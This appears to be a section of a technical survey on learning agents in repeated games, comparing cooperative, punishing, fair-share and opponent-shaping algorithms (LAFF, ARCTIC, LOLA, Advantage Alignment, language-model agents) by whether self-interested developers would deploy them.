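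In some games, the outcome with the largest total payoff leaves one agent below its security level, so this version lets agents pay each other. Suppose that every morning company B can either drive its own route, which earns B 1 and company A nothing, or make a detour, which earns A 2 and B nothing. The detour has the larger total, but B can secure 1 without it. The proof sketch sets A's payment at half of the two companies' combined gain over their security levels, which is 0.5 here and too little to persuade B. The argument works if the payment is instead half the difference between their gains. A gains 2 and B loses 1, so A should pay 1.5, which leaves each company 0.5 above its security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference is zero, which fits the paper's remark that a symmetric dilemma needs no payments.

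This result strongly supports the third step of the argument from self-interest, that a developer would prefer to deploy the cooperative agent. Once a rival has deployed this algorithm, a developer gains nothing in the long run by deploying a different one, such as an extortionist. The fourth step also follows, at least for the players in the table, because their total payoff is as large as possible.

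However, the construction gives up the second step. A punisher ignores its own payoff, so it can fall well below its security level. In the version of Chicken described earlier, an agent that always yields gets at least 1, but punishing means refusing to yield. If a hostile opponent also refuses, the punisher gets 0 for as long as the match lasts.

The algorithm also requires both developers to use the same rule for selecting the target equilibrium. An earlier conference version, Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, uses an ordering, similar to alphabetical order, that both sides agree on in advance. If two developers install different rules, each agent will treat the other's normal play as a deviation and punish it indefinitely. Any Nash equilibrium of the single-round game can serve as the target, so there may be many incompatible versions. Brafman and Tennenholtz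 suggest that a mediator with no enforcement power could propose the algorithms.

### When agents cannot see each other's payoffs

The existence proof assumes that each agent sees what the other earns. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that without this there may be no efficient learning equilibrium. Their proof uses two tables:

**Table 1**

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays top | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
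| A plays bottom | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

**Table 2**

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| A plays bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |

A's payoffs are the same in both games, so A cannot tell which one it is in. The only equilibrium of the first game is top and left, where A gets 6 and B gets 9, and the only equilibrium of the second is bottom and right, where A gets 1 and B gets 500. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to reach the equilibrium of whichever game is being played. But in the first game, B can act as if it were playing the second. A then plays bottom, and B gets 10 instead of 9 while A drops from 6 to 1. The version that aims for the largest total has the same problem.

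This matters in practice because companies can often see each other's actions but not each other's costs. A delivery company knows whether its rival carried the parcels, but not what that cost. However, the theorem applies to algorithms that must work for every possible payoff table, and narrower classes of games can be easier. If the agents always receive identical payoffs, each needs to see only its own payoffs. They can play at random until they have very probably tried every pair of actions, and then each repeats the action that earned it the most.

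### Why meeting three good criteria is not enough

Powers and Shoham's three criteria (a near-best reply to a target class of opponents, safety, and good self-play) don't address whether a rival developer would respond by choosing a different algorithm.

The target class for their own algorithm was stationary opponents, which choose moves with the same probabilities whatever has happened before. With that class, an agent that always defects meets all three criteria in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is the best reply to any stationary opponent, it guarantees a payoff of at least 1/4, and two defectors get the payoff of the only single-round equilibrium. So the criteria do not guarantee even the first step of the argument, which is that the agent earns nearly the payoff of mutual cooperation with a willing partner.

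In Chicken, an algorithm that meets the criteria is not an equilibrium choice. Suppose two developers choose between such an algorithm and a simple bully that never yields:

| | Rival deploys adaptive algorithm | Rival deploys bully |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy adaptive algorithm | at most 2.5 each, if they share equally | about 1, 4 |
| Deploy bully | 4, about 1 | 0, 0 |

The largest total payoff in any round is 5, so two copies that share equally can average at most 2.5 each. A developer can get 4 by switching to the bully. Any algorithm that meets the criteria would be exploitable in this way, because the bully is a stationary opponent and the best-reply requirement makes the algorithm yield to it. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agent would refuse to yield, but it would give up its own safety by doing so.

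### Enforcing a fair share

In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) looked for an algorithm that adapts to many opponents without rewarding bullies. They define a fair outcome as the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In their version of Chicken, if only one player yields, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. Both get 0.5 if both yield, and both get 0 if neither does. Yielding guarantees a player at least 0.25, which is the security level. The fair solution is to let a public coin flip decide who yields, which gives each player 0.625 on average.

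The fair solution also has to be enforceable. If an agent can punish a deviation for K rounds, the other player's total payoff from K rounds of the fair solution must exceed its total from K rounds at its security level plus what it gained by deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, one round of punishment is enough, because the deviator loses twice as much in that round as it gained by defecting.

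Their algorithm, LAFF (for "Lead and Follow Fairly"), tries several approaches, starting with those with the highest potential payoffs. It first tries to learn a best reply, then tries to bully the other player into accepting a smaller share, then offers and enforces the fair solution, and finally switches to a safe strategy. Between these approaches, it returns to learning a best reply with a lower payoff target. It moves on whenever its average payoff falls clearly below the current target.

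LAFF uses two tests to protect itself from exploitation. While it is learning a best reply, it checks whether its average payoff has stayed below a fairness threshold set by its developer. While it is playing safe, it checks whether the other player is getting more than a fair share. If either test is positive, LAFF switches to enforcing the fair solution. It plays its part in that solution and answers each deviation with the shortest punishment that makes deviating unprofitable.

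DiGiovanni and Tewari measure success by regret, which is the difference between a benchmark and what the agent actually earned. The benchmark depends on the opponent:

| Opponent | Benchmark for LAFF |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule with limited memory, not exploitative | Payoff of the best reply |
| Learner that insists on a fair share | LAFF's own fair share |
| Learner that accepts any enforceable deal | The most LAFF could extract |
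| Unpredictable opponent | Security level |

They proved that, with high probability, total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3). Average regret per round is therefore roughly proportional to 1/T^(1/3), so it is about ten times smaller in a match a thousand times longer. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* obtained the same rate for two copies of an algorithm that must learn the payoffs as they play, and proved that essentially no algorithm can do better at that task.

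The second part of the theorem shows that if an opponent uses a fixed rule that leaves LAFF clearly below its fairness threshold, that opponent cannot average more than its own fair share in the long run. The opponent therefore gains nothing by bullying LAFF instead of cooperating, but it does not always end up worse off. The proof assumes that both sides know the payoffs and share a public source of randomness, and that an enforceable fair solution exists.

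In Chicken, a bully does earn less than it would by cooperating. LAFF yields only when the coin flip makes it LAFF's turn, which is half the time. The bully gets a payoff of 1 when LAFF yields and 0 when LAFF refuses, so it averages 0.5, compared with 0.625 from cooperating. But LAFF averages only 0.125, half its security level.

No agent could avoid this conflict. If an agent yields to a permanent bully in a fraction y of rounds, the bully averages y per round and the agent averages 0.25y. To keep the bully at or below 0.625, the agent can yield in at most 62.5% of rounds, which gives it less than 0.16 per round. It then cannot be ε-safe over a long match for any small ε. DiGiovanni and Tewari's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee safety against opponents that would get more than their fair share from an agent playing safe. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this conflict, because refusing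 to cooperate is also the safe choice. The second and third steps of the argument are thus compatible in only some games.

They also ran a tournament of eight algorithms in 11 games, with 50 trials of 200,000 rounds each. Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience which actions pay best, represents opponents that will follow any leader. The average payoffs for three of the algorithms were as follows (some games are asymmetric, so the two roles give different numbers):

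| | Rival deploys LAFF | Rival deploys bully | Rival deploys Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.66 |
| Deploy bully | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.63 |
| Deploy Q-learning | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.74 |

Among the eight algorithms, LAFF was a best reply to itself by a small margin. Against LAFF, another learning algorithm, M-Qubed, would have earned 0.76 instead of 0.77 in one role and 0.72 instead of 0.74 in the other. A bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Tewari think developers would find it easier to settle on LAFF because they would not have to agree on who would be the bully. In simulated populations where successful algorithms spread, LAFF on average took over completely.

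These results are good evidence for the third step but weaker evidence for the fourth. Two LAFF agents earned 1.51 between them, slightly less than the 1.54 of a bully and a Q-learner and the 1.57 of two Q-learners. LAFF also exploits partners that let it, as the 0.90 it earned against Q-learning shows. And because it uses a fixed standard of fairness, it may punish a partner that is trying to cooperate by a different standard, as the paper acknowledges.

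### Partners that no learner can rely on

LAFF's guarantees cover only certain kinds of opponents. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that an agent cannot have such guarantees without some restriction on its opponents.

The simplest example is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A learner can only tell it apart from an unconditional cooperator by defecting. If the learner never defects, it misses the 1/4 a round it could gain by exploiting the unconditional cooperator. If it defects, it loses 1/2 a round against grim trigger for the rest of the match. The best compromise is to defect for the first time about two thirds of the way through, or to randomize to the same effect, but the learner's average regret is still about 1/6 against both.

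Grim trigger never forgives, so it might seem an unfair test. But Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem concerns partners that always forgive mistakes, in coordination games where both players want the same outcome. For any learning algorithm, there is such a partner against which its average regret is at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where N is the number of actions and δ can be very small. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the bound is close to 0.32 with ten actions and 0.48 with a hundred. It approaches one half as the game grows. (With only two actions it is close to zero, so it adds little for the small tables used here.)

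The theorem weakens the first step of the argument, because even when a partner is willing to cooperate with anyone who behaves in the right way, a learner may fail to discover what that way is. It is less clear how much this matters for real agents, since the partner in the proof is chosen to defeat a particular learner and may be one that no computer program could implement. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally, changing their behaviour only in ways that serve their own interests. That seems reasonable for an agent whose developer wants it to earn money, but it excludes the hostile opponents that the safety guarantee is meant to protect against.

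Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* by restricting the partner's memory. Regret usually compares an agent's payoff with what another strategy would have earned if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. Their measure accounts for how the opponent would have responded to that other strategy. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that minimize the usual regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat agents get 0.6 each and have low regret by the new measure.

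Liu and colleagues proved that regret of this kind cannot generally be made small unless the opponent's memory is imperfect. Limiting that memory to the most recent rounds isn't enough, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. Grim trigger, for example, needs to remember only one round. It defects if either player defected in the previous round, so once it defects, its own last move makes it defect again in every later round. They therefore require the influence of old events to fade exponentially. Strict tit-for-tat does not meet this condition, but one of their algorithms can handle a version that plays at random a fixed share of the time, as long as opponents change their strategies slowly.

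The new measure of regret partly restores the first step, since an agent can learn to cooperate with partners that forgive past defections. It helps less with the third step. Two agents that always defect also have no regret by this measure, because neither could have earned more against the other. A developer could therefore minimize this regret and still end up with mutual defection.

### Opponents that know the algorithm

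A rival developer may study an agent before choosing how to play against it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) analyses this case. In its model, a learner commits to an algorithm, and an opponent who knows the algorithm plays whatever sequence of moves earns it the most. The learner does not know the opponent's payoffs, only the probabilities of several possible payoff functions.

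Many standard learning algorithms are "no-regret", meaning that their average regret against the best fixed action goes to zero. This property does not protect them from a strategic opponent. For example, in a repeated auction, a seller can take the entire value of the deal from a buyer who uses certain no-regret algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed how to compute the best no-regret algorithm efficiently, even when the opponent's payoffs are uncertain.

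In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a no-regret algorithm can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, because each act of cooperation adds exactly 1/4 to its regret whatever the other side does. Cooperative agents belong to the wider class of algorithms that don't have to be no-regret. For that class, the paper's method is fast only if the game is small or the opponent has few possible payoff functions. A central part of the calculation is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

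For developers who cannot see each other's payoffs, this is more encouraging than Brafman and Tennenholtz's negative result, because a developer with a reasonable estimate of its rival's payoffs can still work out a good algorithm to deploy. But the result supports a different version of the third step, since the algorithm chosen this way is the one that earns its developer the most. In Chicken, against an opponent that will adapt, that algorithm is a bully. The calculation also assumes that only one developer commits. If both try to commit first, they again face the game of two bullies.

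*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that two algorithms, which may have different regret guarantees, can reach any equilibrium compatible with both guarantees, and that each keeps its guarantee against any other opponent. Two developers can therefore agree on algorithms that reach the outcome they want, if their guarantees allow it, and still be protected against other opponents.

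Developers are unlikely to find one practical algorithm that no strategic opponent can steer to its own advantage in any game. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that a fast algorithm with this property would also give a fast way to approximate Nash equilibria in every two-player game, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. The difficulty grows with the number of actions, so good algorithms may still exist for small games or for particular kinds of large ones. Developers will therefore probably have to prove the third step separately for each kind of game.

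### Misinforming one's own agent

Developers also decide what to tell their agents. An agent that divides gains fairly needs to know what its developer wants, and the developer may earn more by giving it false information.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, worked out exactly when a principal can gain by lying to its agent. The agent's "within-range regret" is the difference between the payoff of the best action that any report from its principal could lead it to take and the payoff of the action it takes after an honest report. Dube proved that this regret equals the most the principal can gain by lying. Honesty is therefore optimal only if the agent, when told the truth, already takes the best action that any report could have produced.

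Suppose, for example, that an agent in an auction bids whatever value its principal reports, the item is worth 1 to the principal, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the winner pays its own bid, a principal that reports honestly gains nothing, because it pays 1 for an item worth 1. If it reports 0.5, it wins half the time and gains 0.25 on average, so the within-range regret is 0.25. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, honest reporting is best. The result also depends on the agent. According to Dube, earlier work by Kolumbus and Nisan found that for agents that learn to minimize regret, honest reporting is best when the winner pays its own bid but not when it pays the second-highest bid.

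The same thing can happen in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example of hidden payoffs. Suppose B's agent plays the equilibrium of whichever game its developer describes. If the first table is true, the developer gets 9 by being honest and 10 by telling the agent that the second table is true, so the within-range regret is 1. A then gets 1 instead of 6, even though B's agent deceives nobody on purpose.

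Restrictions on an agent can create the same incentive. Dube considers a rule that caps bids at 40 percent of the reported value when the best bid is half of the true value. The principal can get around the cap by overstating the value by 25 percent. A fairness rule may have a similar effect. If an agent guarantees each side an equal gain over its security level, its developer has a reason to overstate what it could earn without a deal. This incentive to misreport weakens the fourth step of the argument. Even if every developer deploys a cooperative agent, the agents may cooperate based on false information, and the total payoff may be smaller than if everyone had told the truth.

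## Simulated matches between trained agents

When nobody can prove which agent a developer should deploy, simulation can give an approximate answer. Researchers let every agent play every other and treat the average scores as the payoffs in a game where each developer chooses an agent. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies this method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, to pricing algorithms.

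A table like this covers only the agents the researchers included, so adding another can remove an equilibrium. The result also depends on which part of the match is scored. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) compared pricing algorithms scored throughout learning with the same algorithms scored only after learning, and the equilibrium was very different. The paper argues that scoring only after learning mainly suits developers who collude, because it assumes that their agents train together and that no one minds what the agents earn while learning.

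### How Roman and colleagues trained their agents

Roman and colleagues tested four kinds of agent in 100-round matches. The selfish baseline used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it leads to higher payoffs. The naive cooperator learned to expect that cooperation would be rewarded. ARCTIC, the risk-capital agent, learned to expect this only as far as its capital allowed. The fourth agent always defected.

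The agent first trained in an environment where cooperating benefited it, so that it would learn that cooperation is beneficial. Its training partner's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs if the agent had cooperated often enough, and only the partner's own payoff otherwise. The trained agent then moved to the ordinary game.

The agents were very small neural networks, with two layers of 32 units and a memory layer. Roman and colleagues trained each agent three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores over 300 matches. Their tables give no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. They didn't analyse the scores as a game between developers, so the conclusions below about what developers would choose are this report's own, based on their scores.

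### ARCTIC in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Each cell shows the total score of the agent on the left. Two agents that always cooperated would score 75 each, and two that always defected would score 25.

| | Against selfish baseline | Against ARCTIC | Against naive cooperator | Against permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 25.01 | 25.54 | 70.29 | 25.00 |
| ARCTIC | 24.83 | 34.12 | 57.84 | 24.82 |
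| Naive cooperator | 9.91 | 46.72 | 55.21 | 9.89 |
| Permanent defector | 25.01 | 25.56 | 70.34 | 25.00 |

Suppose developers can choose only between ARCTIC and the selfish baseline. ARCTIC scores 0.18 less than the baseline against a baseline opponent, but 8.58 more against an ARCTIC opponent. ARCTIC is therefore the better choice once about 2% of opponents use it. Even if the true loss against baselines were three times as large, the threshold would only be about 6%. This is good evidence that a self-interested developer would prefer ARCTIC, which cooperates cautiously, to a purely selfish agent.

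Adding the naive cooperator changes the result because it scores 46.72 against ARCTIC, more than ARCTIC scores against itself. Each time an agent cooperates, it lowers its own score by 0.25 and raises its partner's by 0.75, so how often each side cooperated can be calculated from the two scores in a match. The naive cooperator cooperated in about 60% of rounds against every opponent, even the permanent defector. That gave ARCTIC plenty of capital, and it cooperated in about 49% of rounds in return. Two ARCTIC agents cooperated in only 18% of rounds because each waited for the other.

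If every rival deploys ARCTIC, a developer does best by deploying the naive cooperator, so universal deployment of ARCTIC is not an equilibrium. The switch also helps the rival, whose ARCTIC agent then scores 57.84 instead of 34.12. But the best reply to a naive cooperator is a permanent defector, which scores 70.34 against it. Universal defection is an equilibrium. So is a mix of about 42% ARCTIC, 28% naive cooperators and 30% permanent defectors, in which each kind averages about 38. Developers would be better off in this mix than if everyone defected, but would get only about half of what full cooperation offers.

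### ARCTIC as insurance in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, the selfish baseline learned to cooperate without any help. Two agents that always cooperated would score 100 each.

| | Against selfish baseline | Against ARCTIC | Against naive cooperator | Against permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 99.53 | 78.61 | 99.78 | 0.13 |
| ARCTIC | 94.31 | 27.02 | 93.52 | 24.85 |
| Naive cooperator | 99.34 | 78.17 | 98.66 | 0.34 |
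| Permanent defector | 74.84 | 25.31 | 74.43 | 25.02 |

The permanent defector is a hostile agent in these matches because, against a baseline, it gives up about 25 points of its own to lower its partner's score by 99. Compared with a baseline, ARCTIC scores 5.22 less against a baseline opponent and 24.72 more against a hostile one, so it has the higher expected score if more than about 17% of opponents are hostile and the rest are baselines.

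ARCTIC is much less attractive as insurance when other developers use it too. Two ARCTIC agents score only 27.02 each, while a baseline scores 78.61 against ARCTIC. If all the opponents that aren't hostile use ARCTIC, a developer does better by also using it only if more than about 68% of opponents are hostile. If 30% are hostile, only about one in eight of the remaining developers would choose ARCTIC over the baseline. If everyone adopted it, they would lose nearly all the gains from cooperation that selfish agents get in this game, so the prediction that everyone benefits when all developers deploy the safe agent fails in this game.

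### Starting with more capital

The agents in both tables started with no risk capital. Roman and colleagues also tested ARCTIC with the maximum capital of 1.

| | No starting capital | Full starting capital |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: ARCTIC against its copies | 34.12 | 45.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: ARCTIC against permanent defector | 24.82 | 24.64 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: naive cooperator against ARCTIC | 46.72 | 50.46 |
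| Stag Hunt: ARCTIC against its copies | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| Stag Hunt: ARCTIC against permanent defector | 24.85 | 24.60 |
| Stag Hunt: selfish baseline against ARCTIC | 78.61 | 81.92 |

With full capital, ARCTIC loses at most 0.25 points more against a permanent defector over the whole match, and it scores much higher against copies of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC still becomes worth using once about 2% of opponents use it, but the gain from meeting another ARCTIC agent more than doubles. The naive cooperator still scores higher against ARCTIC than ARCTIC itself does, though its lead shrinks from 12.6 points to 5.1.

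The change matters more in the Stag Hunt. If the non-hostile opponents all use ARCTIC with full capital, a developer should use it too once about 26% of opponents are hostile, compared with 68% before the change. If the non-hostile opponents are baselines, the threshold falls slightly, from 17% to 15%. A developer who expects to meet many other cautious agents should clearly deploy the version with capital.

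None of these agents was trained to exploit ARCTIC. The permanent defector tests ARCTIC's safety against the simplest kind of hostility, but the tables do not include an extortionist.

### Caring about the partner's payoff

ARCTIC does badly against its copies in the Stag Hunt because neither wants to cooperate first. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, had proposed a more direct solution. They change what the agent learns to maximize, so that it values

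(1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's payoff

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The developer still cares only about its own agent's payoff. The aim is to choose an α that ends up raising it.

They assume that each player has a belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate, chooses the best reply to that belief, and updates the belief after seeing the partner's move. The players settle on cooperation if both start out confident enough that the other will cooperate, and on defection if both start out too doubtful. According to their theorem, raising either player's α increases the range of starting beliefs that lead to cooperation. One player with α above some value is enough to bring about cooperation from almost any starting point.

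With the Stag Hunt payoffs used here, a selfish agent cooperates if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is at least 1/2. For an agent with a positive α, that threshold falls to 1/2 − 1.5α. At α = 1/3, the agent cooperates whatever it expects, because its partner gets 3/4 even if the partner defects. A partner that learns from experience will soon cooperate too, and both then get 1 per round instead of the 1/4 from mutual defection.

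This agent has no protection against hostile opponents, since it gets 0 whenever its partner defects. If selfish agents would otherwise have settled on mutual defection, deploying the prosocial agent is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of its partners adapt. It does even worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent with α above 1/4 would always cooperate and a selfish partner would learn to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this and recommend conditional cooperation in such games.

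In simulated two-player Stag Hunts, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. Larger groups were harder to influence:

- **Star network:** Four agents each played only with a fifth agent in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would cooperate.
- **Fully connected network:** All five agents played one another, and a single prosocial agent had little influence.
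- **Weak-link game:** Five players each chose an effort level from 0 to 5. Everyone paid for their own effort, but the project's success depended on the lowest one. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial and success was worth a lot.

Making one agent prosocial also helped less when cooperation was hard to discover. In a grid game where a stag chased the nearest player, agents moving at random rarely reached it together, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it. In a harvesting game, where cooperating meant waiting for plants to ripen, an agent could easily learn from a partner that waited.

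### Testing whether a partner is cooperating

A developer in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs an agent that punishes defection. This is difficult when the partner is still learning, because a partner that defects may be selfish or may be exploring on the way to a cooperative strategy. Clifton and Riché proved in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (June 2020) that the problem has a solution if each agent can verify whether the other is following the agreed learning algorithm.

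In Clifton and Riché's construction, both agents learn to maximize a shared welfare function, such as the sum of their payoffs. They divide the match into blocks. If one agent departs from the algorithm in one block, the other punishes it in the next block and then returns to cooperation. Under certain conditions on how quickly the agents learn, the pair forms a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, a learning equilibrium that also reaches at least a local maximum of the welfare function. Clifton and Riché did not work out when those conditions hold.

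Companies usually can't inspect each other's algorithms. Later that year, Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, built an agent that has to judge from its partner's actions. They called it learning tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

1. It learns a cooperative strategy that maximizes the sum of payoffs and a punishment strategy that minimizes its partner's payoff.
2. It fits two models to its partner's recent actions. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximize the sum of payoffs and estimates only how much it explores. The other can fit any behaviour.
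3. After every 20 rounds, it resamples the data many times and checks how often the second model fits better.
4. If that share is higher than a cutoff q, it punishes for the next 20 rounds and announces that it is doing so, to keep its partner from treating the punishment as a defection.

The higher q is, the stronger the evidence the agent needs before it punishes its partner. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs the same test on its own behaviour and defects whenever it expects to go unpunished. It has to guess the other agent's q to do this.

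They then treated the choice of agent as a game. One developer chose the cutoff for its learning tit-for-tat agent. The other could choose either learning tit-for-tat or an exploiter, each with three possible cutoffs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection pays −2. These four results matter most, where "strict" means a cutoff of 0.55, "lenient" means 0.95 and the exploiter expects a lenient test:

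| | Rival deploys strict learning tit-for-tat | Rival deploys exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy lenient learning tit-for-tat | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| Deploy strict learning tit-for-tat | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

An agent with a strict test detects the exploiter and greatly lowers its payoff, but two strict agents also punish each other by mistake. Using a lenient test avoids many of those mistakes but lets the exploiter profit. In the only equilibrium of the full table, the first developer deploys the lenient agent with probability 0.88 and the strict one with probability 0.12. The second deploys the strict agent with probability 0.88 and the exploiter with probability 0.12. Their expected payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, respectively.

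Both developers therefore get most of the benefit of cooperation, even though one of them sometimes cheats. The exact probabilities are less reliable, since the standard errors are as high as 0.1 and some of the differences that determine the equilibrium are smaller. The scores also cover only the first 4,000 rounds, including the period when the agents were still learning. By the end, every pairing had reached almost full cooperation, including those with exploiters. Exploitation happened mainly in the early rounds, so it matters most to a developer whose agent will have many short relationships.

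The method assumes that both developers have chosen the same welfare function and know each other's payoffs. Clifton and Riché point out that developers would have a reason to misrepresent their own payoffs.

### Influencing how a partner learns

Learning tit-for-tat has explicit rules for cooperation and punishment. In opponent shaping, agents can learn to cooperate and punish on their own by accounting for how their actions affect what the other side learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known early method.

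A naive learner adjusts its strategy to earn more against its partner's current strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that usually leads it to defect. LOLA predicts its partner's next adjustment and maximizes

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here V₁ is the agent's own expected payoff, θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings that determine the two strategies, and Δθ₂ is the change a naive partner would make to θ₂ next. That change depends on how the LOLA agent plays. If the LOLA agent returns cooperation, its partner learns to cooperate more, which raises the LOLA agent's payoff.

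In the same version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Clifton and Riché later used, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 at the end of training, and pairs of naive learners −1.98. In 81% of cases, the LOLA agents had learned to play tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also let LOLA and naive learners play each other, which gives another small developers' game:

| | Rival deploys naive learner | Rival deploys LOLA |
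|---|---|---|
| Deploy naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| Deploy LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice whatever the rival deploys, so a developer choosing between these two agents doesn't need to predict what others will do. A more elaborate version that assumes its opponent is using LOLA scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than LOLA itself did. These results support the argument from self-interest more strongly than ARCTIC's scores do. However, the agents could see each other's settings, which rival companies would normally keep secret. In a grid game where agents collect coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own rather than their partner's when they had that access, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the settings from behaviour.

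*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explained why shaping leads to cooperation. An agent that can influence a naive learner does best by extorting it. Two extortionists with fixed strategies would soon stop cooperating, but if both continue to learn, each rewards the other for cooperating more, and their strategies gradually become fair.

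This worked only when the shaping agents also trained with naive learners, which taught them that their actions could change a partner's later behaviour. A group made up entirely of shaping agents remained stuck in mutual defection. LOLA avoids this problem by having each agent model its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA look many learning steps ahead, the modelled partner became too different from the real one, and both agents then tried to extort each other and did badly.

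Their own algorithm learns from how its partner's behaviour changes over many episodes, and doesn't need access to the partner's settings. They tested it in a game where two agents harvest apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river. The shaping agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, though those partners still earned more than they did with other learning agents. When two shaping agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

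A developer therefore has selfish reasons to deploy a shaping agent, which can take advantage of naive learners and cooperate with agents like itself. But its losses against a hostile opponent have no proven limit, and it can shape only partners that keep learning.

### A simpler rule that works in larger games

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for an agent than that agent could have expected on average. A standard learner repeats actions with a high advantage for itself. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage, A₁, with

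A₁ + βγ × (the agent's own recent advantages) × A₂

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the effect and γ is the weight on later rounds. If the agent has been doing well, actions that help its partner become more likely. If it has been doing badly, they become less likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result resembles tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues tested fixed versions of their agents against opponents trained in other ways. In a game about dividing items that each side values differently, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and did not let an opponent that always defected exploit them. Agents trained to maximize the sum of payoffs also did well with copies of themselves, but selfish agents exploited them, a weakness Peysakhovich and Lerer had warned about.

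The researchers also tested the agents in a game where seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the agent under test played alongside two agents that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. They had selected the best of ten trained agents for this test, so a typical one may score lower.

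They proved that their rule doesn't disturb strategies that are already in equilibrium. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the rule wouldn't push two permanent defectors towards cooperation. The rule also uses the partner's payoffs during training, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

### What larger models have changed

Most of the experiments above used small networks that started with no knowledge of the world. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models also learn to defect easily, even though they have been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and cooperation. When several open language models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, they consistently became greedy. These greedy agents could also exploit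 GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that had not been trained on the games and was too willing to cooperate.

Each agent in this experiment learned to maximize its own payoff, although no developer set out to build an exploitative agent. If companies train their agents separately in this way, mutual defection is likely even when the original models were cooperative.

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. They sometimes matched an agent with earlier versions of itself so that it wouldn't adapt only to its latest copy. The trained models cooperated with one another and punished greedy players, including in a game where each player privately learns how much the coins are worth to it and sends a message before proposing a split. The results on shaping from small networks therefore also hold for language models, at least in two-player games.

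Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025) showed that shaping can also do harm. They trained a small language model over repeated matches with an opponent that updated its strategy after every 20-round episode. The shaping model updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the opponent's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the shaping model led the opponent into outcomes that the shaping model could exploit, but in the Stag Hunt it helped both sides coordinate. Shaping that serves a developer's interest may therefore help or harm others, depending on the game and on whether the other side can shape too.

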